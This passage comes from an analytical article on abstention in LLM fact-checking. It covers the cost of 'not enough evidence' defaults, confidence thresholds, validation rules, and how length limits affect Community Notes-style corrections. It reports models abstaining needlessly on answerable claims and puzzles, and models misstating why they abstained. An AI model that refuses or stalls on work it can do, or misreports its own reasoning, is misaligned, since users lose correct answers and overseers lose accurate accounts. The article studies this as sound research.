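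*Sufficient Context* (2024) makes the same distinction between related and sufficient evidence. It classifies whether the retrieved documents are enough to answer a question, and whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. The strongest models of the time did well when the documents were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they were not.

Results on real claims are no better. InFact missed most of AVeriTeC's NEE claims with GPT-4o, though not with Llama 3. In the second AVeriTeC competition, in 2025, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either the NEE claims or the conflicting-evidence claims. These low scores don't measure only failure to abstain, because systems had to return suitable evidence as well as the right verdict, and it is hard to say what evidence a system should return for a claim that lacks it.

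Search can make models abstain less often. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. The more serious problem is that even without search, the models answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions.

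The search results made a much larger difference. Six of the models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, but 89% to 99% of the time when all the documents indicated that the question had no answer. Such documents made up only 13% to 22% of the search results, since people seldom publish pages about what nobody knows. This makes new rumours particularly hard to check, because a search will often find pages about the people and places involved but none saying that the rumour is still unconfirmed.

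Telling models that they may abstain helped, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Instructing the six models to treat abstention as a valid response to an unanswerable question raised their average abstention on such questions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised abstention further, to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. The models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

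Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models abstain when, for example, context is missing or a question is unclear. Training models to reason lowered their performance on it by 24%. Raising a single model's reasoning effort may have a much smaller effect. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's effort from low to high, its abstention on unanswerable questions fell by only 1.2 points.

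In *When Confidence Fails*, a medical study from August 2026, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues replaced the right answer to each of 500 multiple-choice exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option most often, but in only 38% of cases. GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions, chose it in 19%.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for fact-checking. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but that answer wasn't listed, so "None of these" would have been a more accurate option. All five models in the study are also fairly old. Still, the models usually picked a wrong answer even though they didn't have to.

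### When the option itself causes abstention

An NEE option can also lead models to abstain on claims they would otherwise have judged correctly. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested this with 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts that determine whether a conclusion is true or false. Three lightweight commercial models first had to answer "True" or "False", then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. The table gives rounded percentages, averaged over the two sets of puzzles.

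| Model | Right, without the option | Wrong, without it | Right, with the option | Wrong, with it | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83 | 17 | 64 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 73 | 27 | 48 | 7 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82 | 18 | 67 | 6 | 27 |

With the option, models gave on average about 20 fewer right answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones per 100 puzzles. Of the answers they still gave, 91% were right, compared with 79% without it.

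Ling and colleagues then took the puzzles on which the models had answered "Unknown" and asked again without that option. The models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that models deny being able to answer when they can, which is true of some puzzles, but random guessing would have got 50% right. A model that could solve 32% of these puzzles and guessed on the rest would also score 66%. By that estimate, about a third of the abstentions were needless, and the rest were on puzzles the model couldn't solve. An automated classifier found a similar share when applied to the models' written reasoning. It judged that the reasoning had reached the right answer in 41% of the cases where the model went on to answer "Unknown".

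Labeling the option "I don't know", "Indeterminate", or a random word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean") had about the same effect as labeling it "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Models abstained more often on puzzles that took more steps to solve, though the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps. Adding a fifth option to ordinary four-option questions had little effect. The two largest Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, were also much less affected than smaller ones.

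On a logic puzzle, "Unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, but the models may have treated their failure to find a proof as a sign that none existed. A fact-checker can make the same mistake when it overlooks the relevant passage and concludes that the evidence is missing. Asking a model why it abstained is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because in 95% to 100% of cases the models in the study attributed their abstention to the puzzle rather than to their own ability.

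This is a reason to be wary of a prompt that says "when in doubt, answer NEE". Ling and colleagues didn't test that instruction, and logic puzzles differ from news claims. But a model may be uncertain because the evidence is missing or because the reasoning is hard, and the instruction doesn't distinguish between the two. It could lead a model to abstain on a claim that requires combining two figures, even if both are in the evidence. A condition about the evidence is safer, such as "answer NEE if no passage gives the share of people vaccinated". The instruction that Xie and colleagues tested was closer to this, since it concerned questions that can't be answered rather than the model's uncertainty. Developers can estimate the loss for their own system by taking the labelled claims it abstained on and rerunning them without the NEE option, but they should compare the result with what guessing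 would achieve.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

A system can also measure confidence separately and withhold any verdict whose confidence falls below a cut-off. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes such a system for scientific claims. An LLM splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence, and estimates how likely the sentence is to support the condition and how likely it is to contradict it. For each condition, the system takes the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction. Its confidence in the verdict is the largest gap between these two probabilities among the essential conditions.

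Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and is meant to lower the share of errors among the remaining verdicts. The table shows that share for two of the six LLMs on each of two tests, SciFact and PubMedQA. SciFact consists of scientific claims, and PubMedQA consists of biomedical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe".

| Test and model | Errors at 100% coverage | Errors at 90% | Errors at 80% |
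|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Mistral Large | 59.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 Large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention substantially reduces error at moderate coverage, but their figures support this only for SciFact. On PubMedQA, all six models had a higher error rate when they answered 80% of the questions than when they answered all of them. The overall scores imply that the error rate fell at much lower coverage.

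On the SciFact test, a version of the system that skipped the evidence check and always defaulted to "not enough evidence" (NEE) scored 100%, which implies that every claim was labelled NEE. The test therefore measured only how often the system wrongly gave a verdict other than NEE, and can't show how many correct verdicts a cut-off would lose.

A cut-off works well only if the model's confidence estimates are good. When Chen and colleagues changed every verdict that Claude Sonnet 4 gave with less than 80% confidence to "insufficient", the number of recognised cases rose only from 15 to 16 of 59, because Claude was nearly always confident, even when the evidence was inadequate. GPT-5's confidence was more informative in the medical study. It chose a wrong answer in 81% of the altered questions, but did so with high confidence in only 19%, so an 80% cut-off would have stopped about three quarters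 of its wrong answers. However, the same cut-off would probably have withheld many correct answers too, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only about 81%, although it got 83% of them right.

### Refusal rates in public chatbots

Public chatbots decline to answer less often than they used to. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share in which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

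It is unclear whether the chatbots made more errors because they stopped abstaining, since in the same year they also gained web search, their underlying models changed, and NewsGuard tested them on different claims. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share with a false claim rose from 26% to 35%. This could be because the newly answered prompts were harder than the others, or because the chatbots became worse at prompts they would have answered anyway.

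Chatbots can refuse less often without giving worse answers. In a 2025 audit, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists grade chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The chatbots refused less often than in an earlier round by the BBC, yet the quality of the answers in the BBC's part of the study had improved. To find out whether abstaining prevents errors, researchers have to give the same model the same claims with and without the option to abstain, as Ling and colleagues did with their puzzles.

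## How many correct verdicts does a cautious default cost?

An LLM that answers "not enough evidence" (NEE) by default withholds correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. Whether this default is worthwhile depends on how many of each it withholds and how much more harm a wrong verdict does than a missing one.

### When is a verdict worth the risk?

Suppose a right verdict costs nothing, an abstention costs *a*, and a wrong verdict costs a larger amount, *c*. If a verdict has probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Giving the verdict is better than abstaining if

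(1 − *p*) × *c* < *a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*c*.

If *c* = 10 and *a* = 1, the system should give a verdict only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. The threshold falls to 75% if a wrong verdict is four times as bad as an abstention, and to 50% if it is twice as bad. Chow (1970) described this rule for pattern recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose is a version of it. With their 90% threshold, an abstention scores one point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores ten points less.

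An AI note writer on X faces a slightly different choice, because leaving a true post alone does no harm. Suppose a post has probability *q* of being false, and any correction of a false post would be right. The expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *c* from a correction and *q* × *a* from silence. The writer should publish a correction only if *q* is greater than *c*/(*a* + *c*), which is about 91% with the same values of *a* and *c*.

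An experiment can show how large the ratio *c*/*a* must be before a particular form of caution is worthwhile, but it cannot determine *a* and *c* themselves, because they express a judgement about harm.

### The trade between coverage and error

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should make the remaining verdicts more accurate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured this trade-off on 500 short factual questions with twelve versions of four small open models. The models answered every question, and a program then withheld each answer whose estimated chance of being right was below the threshold. The table gives averages over the twelve versions. The last two columns and the accuracy without a threshold are approximations calculated from the study's other figures.

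| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 47% | 47 | 53 |
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 33 | 13 |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 14 | 3 |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 4 | Less than 1 |

Each increase in the threshold loses more correct verdicts per error prevented than the last. Going from no threshold to 50% loses about one correct verdict for every three errors prevented. Going from 50% to 75% loses about two for every error prevented, and going from 75% to 90% loses about four.

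Abstaining can also reduce the number of correct verdicts without preventing any errors. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims. With web search and a forced choice between true and false, it got 93 right and two wrong. A version with more search tools and the option to answer "uncertain" did so six times and got 87 right and two wrong. The forced-choice version was 97.9% accurate, and the version that could abstain was 97.8% accurate on the claims it answered, though Yang describes the latter result as a useful trade-off. The claims were probably too easy to show a benefit from abstaining, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right without any search.

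### Why the threshold needs calibrated confidence

The rule assumes that *p* is known, so the system's confidence must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts to which it assigns a 90% chance of being right are right. If only 70% of them are right and *c* = 10, the average penalty per verdict is 3, three times the penalty for abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate. The estimates don't have to be exact, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, a system with an 80% threshold makes the same decision whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

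Models' stated confidence is often far too high to be used for deciding when to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100. The models abstained hardly any more often as the penalty rose. The researchers then counted a model as abstaining whenever its stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score, but all ten still scored below the 0 they would have received for never answering. Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Its average stated confidence was 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

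Writing the threshold into the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because the models in Moon's experiment responded to the prompt's wording rather than the number. A line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

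A program can enforce a threshold reliably, but it needs labelled examples that resemble the claims it will check. When Moon calibrated the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was worse than never answering. A fact-checker calibrated on old benchmark claims could fail in the same way on new rumours. *R2VC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system with this risk. The system learns to estimate its accuracy from 10,000 labelled examples and changes any verdict with an estimate below 60% to "uncertain". By Chow's rule, a 60% threshold is appropriate when a wrong verdict is 2.5 times as bad as an abstention.

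Confidence must also be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, or a cut-off will remove both equally. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, one tool wrongly flagged about 5% of valid citations whether or not the count included the entries it couldn't verify, so abstaining made no difference to its false alarm rate.

### Four validation rules

A validation rule checks whether the model's reply contains a specific kind of support, such as a passage the model has marked as refuting the claim, so it doesn't need a calibrated probability. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* measures the effect of four such rules by recording every verdict before and after the check.

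The researchers used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, a sequel with claims written to trip up automated systems, and 100 from AVeriTeC. An open model with 9 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 9B, read up to eight passages per claim. It returned a verdict and a justification, and marked whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. In the main test, the passages came from small collections of evidence that human annotators had already selected, so the model nearly always had the evidence it needed. A program then applied these rules:

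- **Stance alignment.** A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the model marked as pointing the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Claim coverage.** For a "supported" verdict, the model must also report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- **Conflict declaration.** If the model marked passages as pointing in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". That verdict also requires passages on both sides.
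- **Attribution review.** If the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said", "announced" or "according to", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

If a verdict fails any rule, the program replaces it with NEE.

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model received a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and wrote in its justification that the claim was refuted, but gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to NEE. This stopped the system from endorsing a false claim, but the system still failed to refute it.

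The model contradicted itself in this way on five claims for which it had all the annotated evidence. Each time, a program that took the verdict from the marked passages would have been right. Ten models tested on identical evidence produced 27 such contradictions, and the marked passages pointed to the right verdict in 19 of them. *VERDI* (2026) reports a related pattern in GPT-4.1-mini, whose reasoning often contradicts its conclusion when the model makes a factual error. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to recheck a claim, and answering NEE straight away discards some of the available information.

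### What the rules removed

Across the 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts to NEE. Ten of those had been right. Five had been wrong and became right, because NEE was the correct label. The other nine were wrong before and after, because the correct label was a different decided verdict.

| Rule | Changed to NEE | Had been right | Became right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
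| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Claim coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All rules | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. The fall came entirely from AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts dropped from 71 to 65 out of 100. A program that always answered "refuted" would get 66 of those claims right.

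Most of the loss came from the attribution review, which withheld ten of the 15 verdicts it examined, including seven that were correct. Two of those seven verdicts were on claims that weren't attributions. One claim said that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and the word "declared" triggered the review. The other said that 35% of revenue "goes to states", and the program misread the noun "states" as a verb. For genuine attributions, the review accepted almost nothing less than an explicit denial as a refutation, so it withheld correct refutations of claims that had originated on satirical websites.

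On real-world claims, the rules removed 14 wrong verdicts and lost ten correct ones. Five of the 14 became correct, and in the other nine, the "neutral" changes, the system said that it didn't know. The researchers conclude that the rules lose more correct verdicts than they gain. That is true of accuracy, which gives no credit for replacing a wrong verdict with "I don't know".

In the study, the system gave 170 right and 52 wrong decided verdicts before validation, and 160 right and 38 wrong afterwards. The rules removed 27% of the wrong verdicts and 6% of the right ones, which raised the accuracy of decided verdicts from 77% to 81%. On AVeriTeC, they removed nine of 19 wrong verdicts and nine of 68 right ones.

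### The break-even cost ratio

The rules introduced 24 abstentions, at a cost of 24*a*, and removed 14 wrong verdicts, which saved 14*c*. They pay off if

14*c* > 24*a*, or *c*/*a* > 24/14 ≈ 1.7.

This system is therefore better with the rules for anyone who thinks a wrong verdict is at least twice as bad as an abstention. If NEE carries no penalty when it is the correct label, the break-even ratio falls to 19/14, or about 1.4.

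The stance alignment rule breaks even if a wrong verdict is 1.5 times as bad as an abstention, and the attribution review if it is 3.3 times as bad. All five verdicts that the conflict rule changed were wrong, so that rule is worthwhile whenever a wrong verdict is worse than an abstention. Without the attribution review, the other rules would have removed 11 wrong verdicts and three correct ones, for a break-even ratio of about 1.3.

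The number of correct verdicts lost also varies between models. In the ten-model comparison, which didn't include the attribution review, the rules changed 114 verdicts. Of these, 57 had been right, 22 became right and 35 were wrong before and after. The rules therefore removed 57 right verdicts and 57 wrong ones, which gives a break-even ratio of 2. The ratio was 1.1 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 8 for Gemma 4 31B, where the rules removed seven right verdicts and one wrong one. Another model lost 17 right verdicts, mostly because it often judged correctly that a claim was supported but also reported that the evidence covered too little of it. The rules therefore need to be tested again with each new model.

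A high cost ratio favours the rules but can also make the whole system worse than abstaining on every claim. Even after validation, 38 of the 198 decided verdicts were wrong, so the system is worth using only if *c*/*a* is below 198/38, or about 5.2. At a ratio of ten, it would do more harm than good on these claims, because its verdicts were 81% accurate and the break-even accuracy is 90%. It would then need a better model, or a stricter test to pick out its most reliable verdicts.

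### False corrections are only part of the count

The 14 wrong verdicts include false corrections, approvals of false claims and mistaken findings of conflict. The study lists the original verdict for 18 of the 24 changes. Among those 18, the rules withdrew ten correct verdicts (eight refutations and two "supported") and eight wrong ones (five "supported", two "conflicting" and only one refutation).

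The other six changes also removed wrong verdicts, but the list doesn't show what those verdicts were. If none was a refutation, the system lost eight correct refutations to prevent one false one, and the break-even ratio for refutations alone is 9. If all six were refutations, the ratio is about 2.1. The evidence that these rules prevent false corrections is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they prevent wrong verdicts in general. The attribution review caused seven of the eight lost refutations, so a better trigger and a less demanding standard might recover many of them.

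All these ratios are based on few cases. With only 24 changes, chance could put the overall break-even ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.6. The researchers also used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new claims. A second run with identical inputs gave a different verdict on 20 claims, although the total number correct changed by only three. The AVeriTeC evidence consisted of annotators' written answers, which are easier to interpret than web pages.

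Much of the caution comes from the model rather than the rules. In the main test, 33 claims labeled "supported" or "refuted" ended as NEE although the model had complete evidence. The rules caused 18 of these abstentions, and the model itself chose NEE in the other 15. For instance, it would not conclude that a film described as science fiction wasn't a horror film, or divide one given number by another to check a percentage. Among the ten models, the share of supported and refuted claims that ended as NEE ranged from 8% to 38%. There were 476 such abstentions in total, and the models themselves chose NEE in 391 of them. Removing the validation rules would therefore recover only a small part of the correct verdicts lost to caution.

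### NEE claims when the evidence includes all of Wikipedia

Claims that the evidence didn't settle were easy to recognise in the main test, because the two FEVER collections contained 46 and 52 passages and had nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65 NEE claims. The researchers then repeated the test on all of Wikipedia, about 5.4 million pages, with the same model and rules.

The system had correctly answered NEE on 49 of the 65 claims. With all of Wikipedia, it did so on only 14. In 48 of its 51 errors it gave a decided verdict, and in the other three it returned no usable answer. On the 128 claims labeled "supported" or "refuted", it got 101 right with either collection. Practically all the loss of accuracy on Wikipedia claims was therefore on those where the system should have abstained. A further test on 714 claims that the researchers hadn't used before gave a similar result, with 67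 of 238 NEE claims right.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when Claude received related evidence that didn't settle a claim. The validation rules do little to prevent it because they require a passage that the *model* classifies as supporting its verdict, so a model that mistakes a related passage for support passes the check. The researchers didn't examine whether the new verdicts were justified, and some may rest on evidence that the annotators missed. But the system gave decided verdicts on 48 of 65 such claims, which suggests that an NEE default can look effective in a small test and rarely apply once the system searches a large collection.

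On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 65 to 36 when archived web pages replaced the annotators' answers, and the rules withdrew 14 correct verdicts instead of 9. Over all three datasets, with the large collections, the rules withdrew 20 correct and 17 wrong verdicts, which gives a break-even ratio of about 2.2.

### Larger models and several roles

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by the same team, tests whether a larger model, or a procedure with several checks, abstains only where it should. It uses 300 other AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 NEE and 45 conflicting. Every model received the same passages for a claim, a mixture of the annotators' answers and passages written for other claims.

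In the multi-role procedure, two roles, each played by a model, propose findings backed by exact quotations. A program checks that the quotations exist. An "auditor" model then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which verdict the quotation is meant to support. The program derives a verdict from the findings that remain, or abstains if there are none.

| Model or procedure | Correct, of 300 (including NEE) | Decided verdicts | Share of those right | Wrong decided verdicts |
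|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 38 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 22 |
| Multi-role procedure, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 36 |

All three larger models abstained more than the smallest one. According to the study's summary, they were no more accurate when they did give a verdict. That fits Gemma and Nemotron, but Qwen 27B was right in 81% of the verdicts it gave, compared with 75% for Qwen 9B. The difference is small enough to be chance.

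Qwen 27B's accuracy is ten points lower than its smaller relative's, but it gave 28 wrong verdicts instead of 50. It also abstained 58 more times, so it is the better choice if a wrong verdict is more than about 2.6 times (58/22) as bad as an abstention. None of the models came near the 90% accuracy required when a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as an abstention.

One claim said that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while Qwen 27B and Gemma answered NEE. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models arguably followed it more closely. However, the researchers had developed that prompt with the 9B model, and they ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. The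 prompt and settings may therefore explain the result as much as model size does.

The multi-role procedure abstained on 44% to 49% of the claims, depending on which models filled the roles. With Qwen 9B in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which Qwen 9B had judged correctly on its own. A rule in the program caused some of this loss. For example, one false claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. In one arrangement, both proposing roles and the auditor agreed that the passages refuted the claim. But the program accepted a comparison of numbers only if the claim stated a time period, and this one didn't. All six arrangements abstained, although three of the models had correctly refuted the claim on their own.

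An extra check can default to the original verdict instead of NEE. In another test, the multi-role verdict replaced the single model's verdict when the roles produced one, and the original stood otherwise. This raised Qwen 9B's correct verdicts from 186 to 195, although it also overturned seven that had been right. A majority vote over five readings by the same model did about as well, with 196.

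Caution didn't eliminate unsupported verdicts either. When the systems in the study had only passages written for other claims, they still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. The multi-role procedure with Qwen 9B gave verdicts on 38 of the 300, only slightly fewer than the single model's 43.

Some of these verdicts were plainly unsupported, though not all were errors. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage said that a different statement came from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing roles quoted this as a refutation, the auditor agreed, and the procedure returned a verdict of refuted. The quotation was genuine and passed every check, but it was irrelevant to the claim.

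## What does a length limit do to the accuracy of a correction?

A length limit reduces the number of statements that can be wrong, but it may also lead the writer to cut the dates, definitions and reasoning that make a correction true and let readers check it. Which effect is larger depends partly on what the writer cuts.

### A note on France and the USSR

*AI Note Writer*, a public website that shows an automated agent's drafts for Community Notes, includes a reply to a post that apparently called the USSR the first country to legalise homosexuality. The draft begins, "If “legalized homosexuality” means decriminalized same-sex sexual acts, France did so in 1791." It adds that the USSR dates from 1922 and so wasn't the first, and gives a link for each date.

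The draft makes three statements: France decriminalised same-sex acts in 1791, the USSR dates from 1922, and the USSR wasn't first. The third follows from the other two, so only two need a source. The "if" clause takes up 71 of the 170 characters of prose, but it only specifies what the post's wording means and adds no factual statement.

Without that clause, the note would be easier to dispute. France had a higher age of consent for same-sex acts until 1982, so a reader who takes "legalized" to mean equal treatment could call 1791 wrong. A human contributor's French note on the same fact, preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), has 54 characters of prose and gives just the year 1791. The web address of its source contains the question of whether the right year is 1791 or 1982, but the note doesn't mention the question.

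A shorter version needn't lose much. "France decriminalized same-sex acts in 1791, before the USSR existed." has 69 characters and includes the definition. It omits the year 1922 and the admission that the post may have meant something else. "False. France legalized homosexuality first, in 1791." has 53 characters but claims more than the draft. It implies that no country preceded France, when refuting the post required only one country that preceded the USSR.

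In another draft on the site, a small cut would make the note misrepresent its source. The draft begins, "The study did not show that eating kimchi removes plastics from humans", and explains that the researchers tested a bacterium from kimchi in the laboratory and in mice. "Eating kimchi doesn't remove plastics from humans" would be shorter, but the study can't establish that.

But cutting the verdict can make a note less likely to be wrong. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the developer nathanpmyoung, includes the prompt for an early AI note writer, with pairs of bad and good notes. One bad note uses 239 characters to call rumours of Donald Trump's death false and mention his recent public activity. The good version uses 64: "Trump was seen golfing on August 29, 2025, according to Reuters." It states only what the source reports and leaves readers to draw the conclusion. The developer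 had found that the system often denied that something had happened after seeing only a small sample of search results.

### How links count towards the limit

X allows 280 characters in a Community Note, including at least one link. Its developer reference, *Create a Community Note*, doesn't explain how links count toward the limit. Links can't count in full, because the France draft would then have 303 characters. nathanpmyoung's published prompt tells the model to count each link as one character.

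A draft about childbirth costs in Japan is consistent with this rule. It has 264 characters without its two links, so if X accepted the draft, each link counts as at most eight characters. If each counts as one, the Japan draft uses 266 characters and the France draft 174. Nothing therefore had to be left out of the France draft to meet the limit, and adding a second source takes almost no space.

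### Fewer statements, fewer errors

If each statement in a text has probability *q* of being right, and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* statements are right is *q*ⁿ. At *q* = 94.5%, a text with three statements has an 84% chance of being free of errors, and a text with six has a 71% chance.

That value of *q* comes from an experiment in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as a virus, and changed only the requested length. A program then split each answer into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results.

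For biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains almost nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, mostly because it has five times as many facts and partly because its error rate is higher.

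The researchers have no obvious commercial interest in the result, but they developed the scoring program themselves. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 facts, so its mistakes are about as common as the errors it was counting. It scored every length the same way, which makes the trend more reliable than the exact percentages. However, longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts, and the program may wrongly reject a fact it can't find.

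Zhao and colleagues also tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** The researchers put a false statement in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. The share of supported facts in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% after a true first sentence).
- **A long preceding text causes errors.** Lengthening an earlier section from 100 to about 400 words lowered accuracy in the next section by only 0.2 points.
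- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** GPT-4o was 2 to 3 points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on one part. The researchers consider this the main cause.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) disputes the first result and argues that errors do snowball within an answer. In its experiment, intervening while the model was writing cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 13 to 33 percentage points, with almost no change in length. These figures are a best case, because the researchers picked the most successful version after seeing the results. The dispute matters less for notes, because three statements leave little room for errors to snowball or for the model to run out of facts.

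Asking for a particular length can also change which facts a model states. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that two models had hallucination rates of 84% and 73% with an unmodified prompt. The rates fell to 12% and 15% when the prompt specified a structure and a length of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. The structure may explain the drop, and the 256-token answers may have been longer than the original ones, so this isn't evidence that shorter answers are more accurate.

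*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares concise and verbose answers that the same model wrote from the same retrieved passages, with 50 answers in each style. GPT-5.1 rated the concise answers as more faithful to the passages, but after a statistical adjustment for length, the verbose answers scored higher. The concise answers therefore had fewer unsupported additions, but the model hadn't used the evidence better. A length limit still helps readers by reducing the number of unsupported statements they see.

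### Requests for brevity and false premises

Brevity can also stop a model from rejecting a falsehood. The best-known evidence comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests by the French company Giskard. The researchers turned satirical articles and similar material into 876 serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. No such plan existed, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement.

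Some prompts asked for a brief answer, for example "in a few words", and others didn't mention length. With the brief prompts, 11 of 17 models were significantly worse at resisting the false information, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change. Each model answered 446 questions with brief prompts and a different 430 with neutral ones, so differences between the questions may have affected individual models' results.

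Giskard sells AI testing, so it benefits when tests reveal hidden failures. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance helped fund the work, and models from DeepMind's parent company were among those tested. Three of the tested models also judged the answers.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's summary of the results, suggests that models fail because a good rebuttal needs space. That may be true of a full explanation, but "I know of no such plan" is only six words long and would have passed the test. A request for a few words may instead lead the model to treat the question as asking for a name.

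*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), Giskard's follow-up, found that reasoning models were better at debunking false claims put to them directly, but no better at resisting questions with a false premise. It reports no new test of brevity, but a fact-checker's task is closer to debunking a direct claim, so the loss from brevity may be smaller for fact-checkers than in the original test.

### Does the size of the limit matter?

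A more detailed experiment suggests that lack of space isn't the main problem. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 requests that each contained a false premise, then repeated them with a length limit. One request asked for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. The table shows how often each model accepted the premise, with and without showing doubt.

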